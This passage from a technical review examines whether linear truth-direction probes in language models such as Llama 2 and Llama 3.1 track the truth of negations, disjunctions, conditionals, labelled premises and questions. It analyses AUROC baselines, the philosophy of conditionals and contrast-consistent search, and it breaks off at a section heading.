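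Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in one model, LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like the association between two names. The probability of the text, measured with LLaMA-2-70B, also correlated positively with truth for the city statements (0.85) and negatively for their negations (−0.63).

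Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along **t**_G but not **t**_P. Bao and colleagues argue that the affirmative and general directions become more alike as models become more capable, which would happen if **t**_P became small compared with **t**_G. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) describes the problem with negation as already addressed. But a solution for "not" may not work for "or", because a disjunction contains two propositions, and one can be true while the other is false.

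Negation can also produce an offset. Bürger and colleagues subtracted each set's own mean when they looked for **t**_G and **t**_P, which hides any offset. But a classifier needs a threshold, and they noticed that affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different ones. Their classifier therefore adjusts its threshold using another direction, which separates negated from affirmative statements. With a threshold learned from other topics, it still misclassified about 200 of the 1,496 affirmative city statements. Almost all of these were false statements that it classified as true, although the AUROC along **t**_G was 1.0. If a change of topic can cause such errors, a change from plain statements to disjunctions easily could too.

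### How the datasets mix true and false parts

Marks and Tegmark built 1,500 conjunctions and 1,500 disjunctions from pairs of their city statements. The conjunctions have the form "It is the case both that A and that B", and the disjunctions have the form "It is the case either that A or that B".

They labelled each disjunction and conjunction as a whole and chose its two statements independently. If each statement had an even chance of being true, three quarters of the disjunctions would be true. To balance the set, they made each statement true with a probability of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. Both statements are then false with a probability of (1/√2)² = 1/2, so half of the disjunctions are false. For conjunctions they used 1/√2, or about 0.71, which makes half of them true.

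Bürger and colleagues extended this to all six topics, with 500 sentences in each new set. They kept the template for conjunctions, but for disjunctions on every topic except scientific facts, they made both halves about the same thing. In one sentence, for example, the two halves give "meat" and "seven" as meanings of the Spanish word "carne". In half of these disjunctions, exactly one disjunct is true, and it is randomly placed first or second. In the other half, both are false.

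This avoids a problem with "either … or", which people often take to mean "one or the other but not both". About 9% of Marks and Tegmark's disjunctions, or some 129 sentences, should have two true disjuncts. These are labeled "true", but a reader who takes "either … or" that way would call them false, and a language model might do the same.

### Probes trained on single statements

Bao and colleagues used the datasets from *Truth is Universal* to test whether probes trained on single statements work on compound ones. They repeated the subject in the second half of each disjunction, instead of using "it", to match the conjunctions more closely. In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, they read the activations at the last token in layer 12 (counting from 0), where true and false sentences differed most relative to the variation within each group.

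They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative and negated statements from all six topics:

- A mass-mean probe, which uses the difference of means.
- Logistic regression.
- A linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between true and false examples.
- A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that can combine the numbers in a hidden state in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

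None of the probes was trained on compound sentences. Bao and colleagues counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success, and all four probes met that standard on both conjunctions and disjunctions. Their scores were notably lower for disjunctions than for conjunctions on three topics: animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret. The probes also succeeded on Mistral-7B, and among the Llama models they did better on the more capable ones.

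A probe can score well above 0.5 on these sentences even if the model judges only one of the two statements. Bao and colleagues describe the task as demanding because the model has to judge both statements, interpret "and" or "or", and work out the truth of the combination. A model that did all this would also give the probes high scores.

### What the last clause alone can achieve

Suppose a probe responds only to the last statement in the sentence, scoring it 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This is plausible because the probes were trained on hidden states at the end of single statements, and the end of a disjunction is also the end of its second disjunct.

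Start with a set in which the four combinations of true and false disjuncts are equally common. Three of them make the disjunction true and one makes it false. To find the AUROC, draw one true disjunction and one false one at random. The false one ends in a false statement, so it scores 0. The true one ends in a true statement two times out of three, and then it scores higher. Otherwise the two tie, which counts as half. So

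AUROC = 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

More generally, if *q* is the proportion of true disjunctions that end in a true statement, the AUROC is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. In Marks and Tegmark's set, 50% of the sentences are true and 29.3% end in a true statement. Any disjunction that ends in a true statement is itself true, so *q* is 0.293/0.5 = 0.586 and the AUROC is 0.79. In the sets where each sentence has at most one true disjunct, *q* is 0.5 and the AUROC is 0.75.

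| First disjunct, second disjunct | Equal mix | Marks and Tegmark's cities | Bürger and colleagues' five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 25% | 8.6% | 0% |
| true, false | 25% | 20.7% | 25% |
| false, true | 25% | 20.7% | 25% |
| false, false | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| **AUROC from the last clause** | **0.83** | **0.79** | **0.75** |

The disjunctions about scientific facts have the same mix as Marks and Tegmark's disjunctions about cities. Conjunctions also give 0.79, because a true conjunction always ends in a true statement and 58.6% of false conjunctions end in a false one.

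A probe that ignores the first disjunct can't do better than this, however finely it grades the second. When the second disjunct is false, the probe can't distinguish disjunctions whose first disjunct is true from those whose first disjunct is false. (In the five-topic sets, the wording of the second disjunct might reveal a little about the first, but probably not much.) The probe can easily do worse. If its AUROC on the last statements alone is only 0.9, its AUROC on the five-topic disjunctions falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

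So an AUROC above 0.5 on these disjunctions is very weak evidence that a probe tracks the truth of the whole sentence. The relevant standard is 0.75 or 0.79, depending on the set.

The mix may also explain part of the gap between conjunctions and disjunctions. A perfect last-clause probe would score 0.79 on the conjunctions and 0.75 on the disjunctions for five of the six topics. Those five include all three topics with a notable gap, but also cities and inventors, for which Bao and colleagues mention no such gap. The mix is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and some real difficulty with "or" may remain.

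### What the random-weights control leaves open

Bao and colleagues' control with random weights showed that the separation comes from training. It doesn't rule out that the probe detects the truth of the last clause instead of the whole sentence, since a trained model could represent either.

The control also used only single statements, with separate ones for training and testing, whereas the compound test's sentences are built from statements that the probes could have been trained on. A probe might then output the label it learned for the wording of the last statement. The six topics have 3,167 affirmative statements and as many negated ones, so training on 70% of them, as Bao and colleagues did, means about 4,400 statements. A hidden state in a Llama 3 model of this size has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has nearly as many weights as training examples and can fit almost any labels,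 including random ones.

The difference of means lacks this flexibility because it only subtracts one average from another, yet it also succeeded on the compound sentences. Memorized wording is therefore probably not the main reason for the results. Repeating the compound test on a model with random weights would be an easy way to check.

### Evidence that more than the last clause matters

Some results suggest that the hidden state at the end of a disjunction contains more than the truth of the second disjunct. *ccs on compound sentences*, an online post, reports tests of Llama 2 70B with answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Logistic regression trained and tested on disjunctions was 97.2% accurate. A probe that used only the truth of the second disjunct would misclassify every disjunction with a true first disjunct and a false second one. Unless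 these made up less than 3% of the sentences, the hidden state must have held information about the first disjunct as well.

But this probe learned from disjunctions, so its success doesn't show that a direction learned from plain statements works on them. The post tests that kind of transfer with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no truth labels. CCS takes pairs of statements that can't both be true and finds a direction along which they get opposite scores. A CCS probe trained on simple answers was 75.9% accurate on other simple answers, 74.8% on conjunctions and 63.8% on disjunctions, against random baselines of 60.2%, 58.4% and 56.4%. Its advantage over the baseline carried over fully to conjunctions, but less than half carried over to disjunctions. The disjunction figures have margins of error of around four points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. The result agrees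 with Bao and colleagues' finding that disjunctions are harder.

Probes may transfer poorly between two kinds of sentence even if the model has a direction shared by both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Training on all domains together worked, so these probes had apparently recovered only part of the general direction. The same could be true of probes that do badly on disjunctions.

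Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements separated true from false compounds better than one trained on affirmative statements alone. Adding compounds to the training data then helped only marginally, which suggests that the truth of compounds does not have a wholly separate direction. But we would expect the same result whether the direction tracked the truth of the whole compound or the truth of its parts, because the two are correlated.

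There is also a hint that models may judge the parts of a sentence before the whole. Marks and Tegmark plotted the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B along their *principal components*, the directions in which they vary most. True and false conjunctions separated at later layers than true and false single statements did. They take this to mean that the model builds up its understanding in stages. However, sentences with two statements also vary more in subject matter, so truth may become one of the largest differences between them only at later layers.

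### Why labels for whole sentences can't settle it

Even an AUROC of 1 wouldn't show that the model had applied "or". Suppose a sentence's score along a direction is the number of true statements it contains. False disjunctions then score 0 and true ones score 1 or 2, which gives an AUROC of 1. The same direction doesn't distinguish "and" from "or", yet it also gives an AUROC of 1 on conjunctions, because true ones score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1.

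Using one threshold for disjunctions and conjunctions would show whether the direction tracks the truth of the whole sentence or only counts true parts. Half of the disjunctions and half of the conjunctions are true, but a sentence with one true part is true with "or" and false with "and". If the direction only counts true parts, no single threshold can classify both types correctly. Accuracy with a shared threshold is therefore more informative here than AUROC, provided that the two templates don't themselves shift the scores by different amounts.

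The search for further truth directions in *Truth is Universal* has a related limitation. Bürger and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the true and false sentences separately in each set, then measured how many principal components were needed to capture the variation among these averages. For affirmative and negated statements, two components explained more than 60% of the variation and closely matched **t**_G and **t**_P. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations produced no significant third component.

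This suggests that the truth of whole compounds doesn't need a large direction of its own. But the averages for true disjunctions combine sentences where only the first disjunct is true with a roughly equal number where only the second is. If the model had a direction that separated these two cases, its effects would cancel in the average, so the method couldn't detect it, however strong it was.

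Another of their results does show that compounds have some feature related to truth besides **t**_G and **t**_P, although it contributed little to classification. When they removed **t**_G and **t**_P from the hidden states, a direction trained on affirmative and negated city statements no longer worked on other topics. Adding conjunctions to the training data restored its performance on the conjunctions and disjunctions of other topics. Candidates for the remaining feature include the truth of a single part and the truth of the whole.

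### Sorting the sentences by their parts

Disjunctions with a true first part and a false second part, such as "Paris is in France or Oslo is in Denmark," are crucial for distinguishing a direction that tracks the truth of the whole sentence from one that tracks the truth of its last clause. At the full stop, the first direction should give such a sentence a high score and the second a low one, because the disjunction is true but its last clause is false. These sentences should be compared with disjunctions in which both parts are false, which also end in a false statement but are false as a whole.

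On the scale used for plain assertions, where true ones score +2 and false ones −2, the possibilities are:

| First disjunct, second disjunct | Last clause only | Whole disjunction | Number of true parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| true, false | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| false, true | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| false, false | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The first two columns of scores differ only for a true disjunct followed by a false one. Separating "or" from mere counting takes all four rows. One way is to take the average score in each row and calculate

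I = S(true, true) − S(true, false) − S(false, true) + S(false, false)

This measures whether the effect of one disjunct depends on the other. It is 0 for a direction that depends only on the last clause and for one that counts true parts. For a direction that tracks the whole disjunction, it is 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −4, because once one disjunct is true, a second true one makes no difference. For a direction that tracks the whole conjunction, which is true only in the first row, it is +4. A model that applied both words correctly should therefore give opposite signs for the two templates. An offset cancels out because it adds the same amount to all four averages.

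The first row is also needed to test whether the model still represents the truth of each disjunct after combining them. Disjunctions with two true disjuncts and those where only the second is true are all true as whole sentences, and all end in a true clause. If a probe trained to distinguish these two groups succeeds on new sentences, it must be using the truth of the first disjunct or something correlated with it. An ordinary whole-sentence probe cannot show this, because both groups are labelled "true" in its training data.

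Bürger and colleagues' five-topic sets have plenty of the crucial sentences, about 125 in each set of 500, but none with two true disjuncts. Marks and Tegmark's city set has all four combinations, with about 311 sentences in each of the mixed rows and 129 in the first row. Researchers could therefore run these tests by re-sorting existing data. They would need to check whether sentences with two true disjuncts score low, since a low score might mean that the model treats "either" as excluding both.

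Marks and Tegmark's templates also allow a direct test of the first disjunct. "It is the case both that Paris is in France" and "It is the case either that Paris is in France" differ in one word, which comes before the proposition, so the model's state at "France" can reflect it. A speaker who continues the first sentence with "and" asserts that Paris is in France, while one who continues the second with "or" does not. If the direction tracks content, the gap between true and false statements should be the same after "either" as after "both". If it tracks what is presented as true, the gap should shrink after "either", even before the second disjunct appears.

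## Conditionals: whether a model uses what is supposed or what it knows

A reader of a conditional supposes that its first half is true, even if it is plainly false. For example, "If Paris is in Italy, the Louvre is in Italy" seems right even though both halves are false, because the Louvre is in Paris. Someone who accepts it sets aside the fact that Paris is in France but keeps the fact that the Louvre is in Paris. A truth direction could score both halves as false, following what the model knows, or as true, following the supposition.

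### What "true" means for a conditional

Testing whether a direction tracks the truth of a conditional as a whole requires knowing what would make the conditional true, and philosophers disagree about that.

On Frege's account, which philosophers call the *material* account, the Louvre sentence is true simply because Paris is not in Italy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the main argument for this view. All you know about two balls, x and y, is that at least one is red. You can then conclude that if x isn't red, y is. The material account supports this conclusion, because it counts the conditional as false only if neither ball is red, which you have ruled out. If the conditional's truth depended on anything beyond whether its two halves are true, ruling out that one case wouldn't be enough to establish it.

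The account does badly with unlikely antecedents. It makes the probability of "if A, then B"

P(not A, or B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B | A))

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. Suppose someone gives Paris a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in Italy, and thinks that if it is, there is a 5% chance that the Louvre is in France. The material account then gives "If Paris is in Italy, the Louvre is in France" a probability of 0.999, although this person would reject it. Anyone who really reasoned this way couldn't tell good conditionals from bad ones whenever the antecedent was unlikely.

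Stalnaker evaluates a conditional by considering a possible situation in which the antecedent is true and as little else as possible has changed. If the Louvre is still in Paris in that situation, then it is in Italy, so the original sentence is true and the version ending in "France" is false.

Other accounts start from a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. Ramsey wrote that when two people argue about "if p, then q" and neither knows whether p is true, they add p to what they already know for the sake of argument and ask how likely q then is. Ernest Adams developed this into the view that the probability of a simple conditional is P(q | p), the probability of q given p. Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, argued that conditionals have no truth conditions, not even ones that depend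 on more than whether the two halves are true. On such a view, people can be more or less confident in the Louvre sentence, but no fact makes it true. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional to a bet. If you bet that a card will be a king if it is a club, and it turns out to be a heart, the bet is off. He therefore held that a conditional with a false antecedent is void, neither true nor false.

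The table shows the values these accounts give for five sentences, on the same invented scale as before (+2 for true, −2 for false, 0 for neither). The second column is for a direction that responds only to the consequent.

| Conditional | Consequent alone | Material | Stalnaker | De Finetti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris is in France, the Louvre is in France. | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| If Paris is in France, the Louvre is in Italy. | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
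| If Paris is in Italy, the Louvre is in Italy. | −2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| If Paris is in Italy, the Louvre is in France. | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| If Paris is in Italy, the Prado is in Italy. | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

A direction that tracked P(B | A) would follow Stalnaker's column. In the first four sentences, that column is +2 exactly when both halves name the same country, so a direction that merely responded to the repeated word would fit it perfectly. The last sentence distinguishes the two because it repeats the country's name, but the Prado is in Madrid, so supposing that Paris is in Italy gives no reason to expect the Prado there.

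Ramsey thought that for someone who is certain that p is false, the question "if p, then q?" no longer means anything, except as a question about what follows from some law or hypothesis. Language models are trained on many texts that place Paris in France, so it would be wise to test them on antecedents they are unsure about as well as on familiar falsehoods.

### Three places to read the Louvre sentence

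The three readings of a truth direction make different predictions as the sentence unfolds.

| Token read | Content | Acceptance | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma after the antecedent | −2 | 0, or +2 if supposing is accepting | +2 on the material account, otherwise 0 |
| last word, "Italy" | −2 | 0, or +2 within the supposition | +2 on the material account and Stalnaker's, 0 on de Finetti's |
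| full stop | −2 | as at "Italy" for the consequent, +2 for the conditional | the same as at "Italy" |

The full stop is the hardest position to interpret, because by then the model may represent both the consequent and the conditional. The text asserts the conditional, so a rise between "Italy" and the full stop would fit the acceptance reading. The content reading predicts −2 only if the direction still applies to the last clause. If the direction now applies to the conditional, the content reading makes the same prediction as the whole-sentence reading.

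The score at the comma is easier to interpret because only the antecedent is complete there. A low score would mean that the model still represents Paris being in Italy as false while supposing it.

### How models judge conditionals

Studies of models' answers give some idea of which account a whole-sentence direction might follow. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models whether a conclusion followed from premises. They used 20 versions of each inference pattern, plus 20 with nonsense words ("the flugel was blimmed") so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about the world. When the models answered directly, accuracy on patterns whose validity nobody disputes, including some with "might" and "must", ranged from 45% for Code Llama 13B to 89.5% for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 50% for guessing.

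Those models are now old, but two of the inference patterns remain useful because they are valid on the material account and invalid on Stalnaker's. One adds a condition to the antecedent, so that "If the match is struck, it will light" becomes "If the match is soaked in water and then struck, it will light". The other swaps and negates the two halves, so that "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" becomes "If it's raining hard, it's not raining". The models largely rejected both, as people do. Holliday and colleagues conclude that models don't interpret "if" as the material conditional.

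Another result suggests that the models weren't always working through the supposition either. In one example, three teams are left in a tournament. The Lakers are far ahead, the Warriors are a distant second and the Celtics have almost no chance. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It is also likely that the Warriors won't win. It doesn't follow that the Celtics are likely to win if the Lakers don't, because in that case the Warriors would probably win. The models that did best elsewhere all accepted this inference when they answered directly. It looks like modus ponens, and Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralized from simpler cases. Letting the models reason step by step helped substantially, but most of the best ones still accepted the inference surprisingly often.

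*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* compares 25 models available by late 2025 with 313 people. In one item, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, nobody has mowed it, and the question is whether Paul got the money. People answered "no" more than 88% of the time in such cases. Eight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4 Fast, also tended to say "no", but they treated "if" as "if and only if" everywhere, even in biscuit conditionals, where people judged the consequent true 57% of the time regardless of the antecedent. Twelve others, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally didn't give the expected "no". The study describes them as following the truth table of the material conditional.

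That description is too strong. "Paul didn't mow the lawn" doesn't settle whether he got the money on any of the accounts above, and Holliday and colleagues list the inference to "no" among the undisputed fallacies. A model that doesn't draw it may be using Frege's, Stalnaker's or Ramsey's account of "if". The study shows that many models don't add "only if" as people do, but not which account they use.

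Ratings can distinguish the accounts better than yes/no answers. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models 144 conditionals set in everyday scenarios. In one scenario, Nicole has sensitive skin and is bad at limiting her time in the sun. In "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned", the antecedent supports the consequent. In others, the antecedent counts against the consequent or is irrelevant to it, as with "If Nicole knows what a computer is". The models rated each conditional from 0 to 100. In a separate task, they estimated how likely the consequent was, supposing the antecedent was true.

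These estimates strongly affected the ratings of all four models. With a plain prompt, increasing the estimate from 0 to 100 raised the rating by an estimated 65 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 21 in Qwen 2.5 72B. Support had a separate effect in most models. At the same conditional probability, Qwen 2.5 72B rated supporting conditionals an estimated 30 points above irrelevant ones, while for Llama 3.1 70B the difference was about one point. People showed both effects more consistently than the models did, and the larger models' ratings weren't always closer to people's.

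Neither the material account nor the view that only P(B | A) matters easily explains an effect of support. The effect fits better with the view in Crupi and Iacona's *The Evidential Conditional* that a conditional is true just when its antecedent supports its consequent. But people may also find a conditional odd, without thinking it false, when its antecedent is irrelevant to its consequent, and acceptability ratings can't distinguish oddness from falsity.

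Orth and colleagues also compared the ratings with the probability that each model gave to the words of the conditional, and found correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. Because these correlations are weak, a direction for likely wording might be easier to separate from the acceptability of conditionals than from the truth of some plain statements, where Marks and Tegmark had found the separation hard.

### A premise that the text calls correct or incorrect

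Unlike the researchers in these studies, Schouten and colleagues examined activations in their experiment on how a premise changes the score of a hypothesis. They used Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning.

One set of prompts comes from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions with the facts that support their answers. A prompt might start with a question about whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Next come the premises, which are labelled correct, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there. The last line is the hypothesis, which labels the answer "June" correct or incorrect. In the other version of the prompt, the same premises are labelled incorrect.

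The other set comes from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image descriptions. Its prompts have the same structure, but the premise and hypothesis describe a picture that the model isn't given, so the text is its only source of information about the picture. By contrast, a model has probably already learned the EntailmentBank premises, so a prompt that calls them incorrect contradicts that knowledge.

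Schouten and colleagues read the activations at the full stop after the hypothesis's "correct" or "incorrect", at every layer. They turned the projection onto the truth direction θ into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−**x**·θ))

Some probes were trained on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed premises marked "correct". The training methods were difference of means, logistic regression, contrast-consistent search and a more stable variant of it.

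Write p(h) for the score of a hypothesis on its own, p(h; q⁺) for its score after a premise marked "correct", and p(h; q⁻) for its score after the same premise marked "incorrect". The *premise effect* is

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

If the model goes by what is stated, calling a supporting premise incorrect shouldn't make the hypothesis more probable than it was alone. The error score E3 measures violations of this:

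E3 = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}

If the model goes by its own belief in the premise, the two labels should have the same effect. E4 measures how far they differ:

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone and 0.7 after "correct", so PE is 0.2. If it scores 0.55 after "incorrect", E3 is 0.25 and E4 is 0.75. If it instead scores 0.4, E3 is 0 and E4 is 1.5. An E4 above 1 with a low E3 therefore means that the "incorrect" label reverses the premise's effect rather than just cancelling it.

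Schouten and colleagues write the model's own belief as a sum over the two possible truth values of the premise. Strictly, that sum is P(H), the probability of the hypothesis alone, so mentioning the premise shouldn't change the score. E4 tests the weaker condition that both labels change the score equally. This is more realistic for a language model, since mentioning a fact could lead the model to retrieve it whatever the label.

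The table gives results for the difference of means, each at its most accurate layer. "Supported" hypotheses are those that follow from the premises.

| Model and data | Probe trained on | Layer | Supported hypothesis after "correct" | After "incorrect" | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, EntailmentBank | hypotheses alone | 19 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| | with premises | 14 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
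| Llama 2 13B, EntailmentBank | hypotheses alone | 20 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| | with premises | 17 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, SNLI | hypotheses alone | 13 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| | with premises | 17 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2 13B, SNLI | hypotheses alone | 19 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| | with premises | 18 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

On EntailmentBank, the label made a large difference. The scores fit a model that relies on what is stated much better than one that relies on its own beliefs, even though the statements marked "incorrect" were true. This held even for probes that had never seen a premise in training, so they can't have learned it from premises. The result counts against the strongest form of the content reading, which holds that the score depends only on what the model knows.

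The SNLI results are less clear. In the 7B model, the probe trained on hypotheses alone scored supported hypotheses slightly *higher* after "incorrect" than after "correct". One possible reason is that "water" suggests "wet" whatever the label. Another is that a rejected description still tells the reader something about the picture. People would be unlikely to deny that a picture shows four children playing in water if it showed a desert, and the description would also be incorrect if there were three children. Schouten and colleagues chose "incorrect" over "not" partly to allow for descriptions that are wrong only in a detail. A high E3 on SNLI may therefore reflect a sensible reading of an odd text.

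The effect of the label also depended on the layer. At layer 9 of Llama 2 13B, the probe trained on EntailmentBank hypotheses alone gave supported hypotheses an average of 0.55 after either label. By layer 20, the averages were 0.72 and 0.57. This would be expected if the model represented what a premise was about before it represented whether the text presented the premise as true, but the probe was also only 63% accurate at layer 9, compared with 94% at layer 20, so the label had little to change there.

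Schouten and colleagues found no layer in Llama 2 7B where a probe beat chance but ignored the premises. One might expect such a layer if the model kept a separate record of what it believed before reading the context. In OLMo, instruction tuning made the scores in later layers more sensitive to the label. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, which is plausible for a model that has learned to take a user's statements as given.

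### Premises that should make no difference

To check whether the probes responded to the content of the premises, Schouten and colleagues also tested premises that were irrelevant to the hypothesis. Some came from elsewhere in the data, and others had every letter replaced at random, so a prompt might include the claim that "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" is correct. They divided the size of the resulting change in the probe's score by the size of the premise effect. A value of 1 means that the irrelevant premise moved the score as far as the relevant one.

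For probes trained on hypotheses alone, many of the values were close to 1. On EntailmentBank, the difference-of-means probe gave 0.68 for scrambled premises and 0.79 for unrelated ones in the 7B model, and 1.48 and 1.20 in the 13B model. In the 13B model, then, scrambled premises moved the score more than relevant ones did. Training the probes with premises lowered the values to between about 0.4 and 0.8 at the most accurate layers.

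Schouten and colleagues take this as evidence against calling the probe's output a belief of the model. That seems fair, but these measures use absolute changes, so they don't distinguish a uniform shift in the scores from a change in gain. An extra sentence that lowered every score by the same amount would count as an error. The relevant premises moved the scores of supported and contradicted hypotheses in opposite directions. How to interpret the error depends heavily on whether the gibberish did this too or only shifted all the scores together.

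Either way, a conditional needs a similar control. If the score of "the Louvre is in Italy" rises after "If Paris is in Italy", the control is its score after "If Lima is in Italy". Only the difference between the two scores can come from the supposition about Paris.

### Moving a premise along the truth direction

The scores so far show that premises affect hypotheses, but not that the truth direction plays a part in this effect. Schouten and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B with EntailmentBank. For premises marked "correct", they shifted the hidden states at the word "correct" and the full stop after it towards "false" at layers 8 to 14, without changing the words of the prompt. Then they measured the hypothesis along the same truth direction.

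Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected if the model now treated the premises as less true. The largest change was about ten percentage points, for supported hypotheses. The logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than the difference-of-means direction, as Marks and Tegmark also found when they steered the model's labels.

The ten-point change is modest compared with the table's result for this model, where changing the label to "incorrect" lowered supported hypotheses by 28 points for a probe trained with premises. The comparison is rough, because a stronger intervention might have had a larger effect, but it leaves open the possibility that premises also affect hypotheses in other ways. Still, unlike decoding alone, the experiment shows that a premise's position along the direction influences how the model treats the next claim.

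### From a declared premise to a supposition

The results show that a truth direction responds to claims asserted in a text, but they don't show whether it also responds to suppositions. Calling a premise correct asserts it, and calling it incorrect asserts its negation, but "If Paris is in Italy" supposes that Paris is in Italy without asserting or denying it.

The same mechanism may not explain both. In Llama 2 13B, pushing a premise towards "false" weakened the support it gave to its hypothesis. On the content reading, the antecedent "Paris is in Italy" scores low without any push. If antecedents passed on support in the same way as declared premises, a false one would give its consequent little support, which would not explain why a model might continue "If Paris is in Italy, the Louvre is in" with "Italy". A model that continues this way must either give the antecedent a higher score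 than the same words would get as a plain statement, or use the supposition through some mechanism other than the truth direction.

One could test this by repeating the intervention at the comma, shifting the antecedent towards "false" and checking whether "Italy" becomes a less likely continuation. The same shift would be applied to a plain premise for comparison. If "Italy" becomes less likely in both cases, the model uses the direction for suppositions as well as claims, as expected on the acceptance reading. If it becomes less likely only after the plain premise, whatever the direction shows at the comma has little effect on how the model reasons from the supposition.

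To find the other route, researchers could adapt a method from *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), which transplants single hidden states between conditionals. In its example, the paper replaces the state at "happy" in "If Dave is nice then he is happy" with the state at "great" from "If Ram is cool then he is great", then asks the model whether Dave is great. Researchers could do the same in an antecedent, replacing the state at "France" in "If Paris is in France" with the state at "Italy" from "If Paris is in Italy". If the model then placed the Louvre in Italy, that one hidden state would be enough to carry the supposition, and researchers could check how much of the state lies along the truth direction.

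## Questions: the same proposition asked, answered and put up for evaluation

Studies of truth directions often describe their material as questions, but the word covers three different inputs:

- Bare question: "Is Paris in France?"
- Answered question: "Is Paris in France? Yes."
- Judgement request: "Is the following correct? Paris is in France. Answer:"

On Frege's view, adding "Yes" to the question amounts to asserting that Paris is in France, so an answered question is close to a plain statement. In a judgement request, the writer doesn't vouch for the sentence about Paris and tells the model to work out whether it is true, but the sentence still has the form and full stop of an assertion. Only the bare question leaves the proposition unasserted and supplies neither an answer nor a statement to judge. Most experiments have used answered questions or judgement requests.

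### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without telling the probe which answers are right. Their method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which came up earlier in connection with disjunctions. It has four steps:

1. Add "Yes" to each question to make a text x⁺, and "No" to make a text x⁻.
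2. Record the model's hidden state at the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the average state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes what the two words contribute by themselves.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each state into a probability p that the text is true.

The training uses no truth labels. Instead, it minimizes the sum of two losses:

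L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is low when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards 0. The confidence loss isn't enough alone, because a probe could make it 0 by calling every text false. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The total is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and 1 if both are 0.

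To answer a question, one averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5. The losses don't determine which end of the direction is "true", since a consistent probe has the same losses when its labels are swapped. Burns and colleagues therefore reported results for the better of the two labellings.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, which included yes/no questions, sentiment and story endings. Without the one model that had been trained on most of these datasets, contrast-consistent search (CCS) averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each label equally often, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

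Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, this lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The models behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model imitating the errors while still encoding the truth.

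### Why the probe reads the answer

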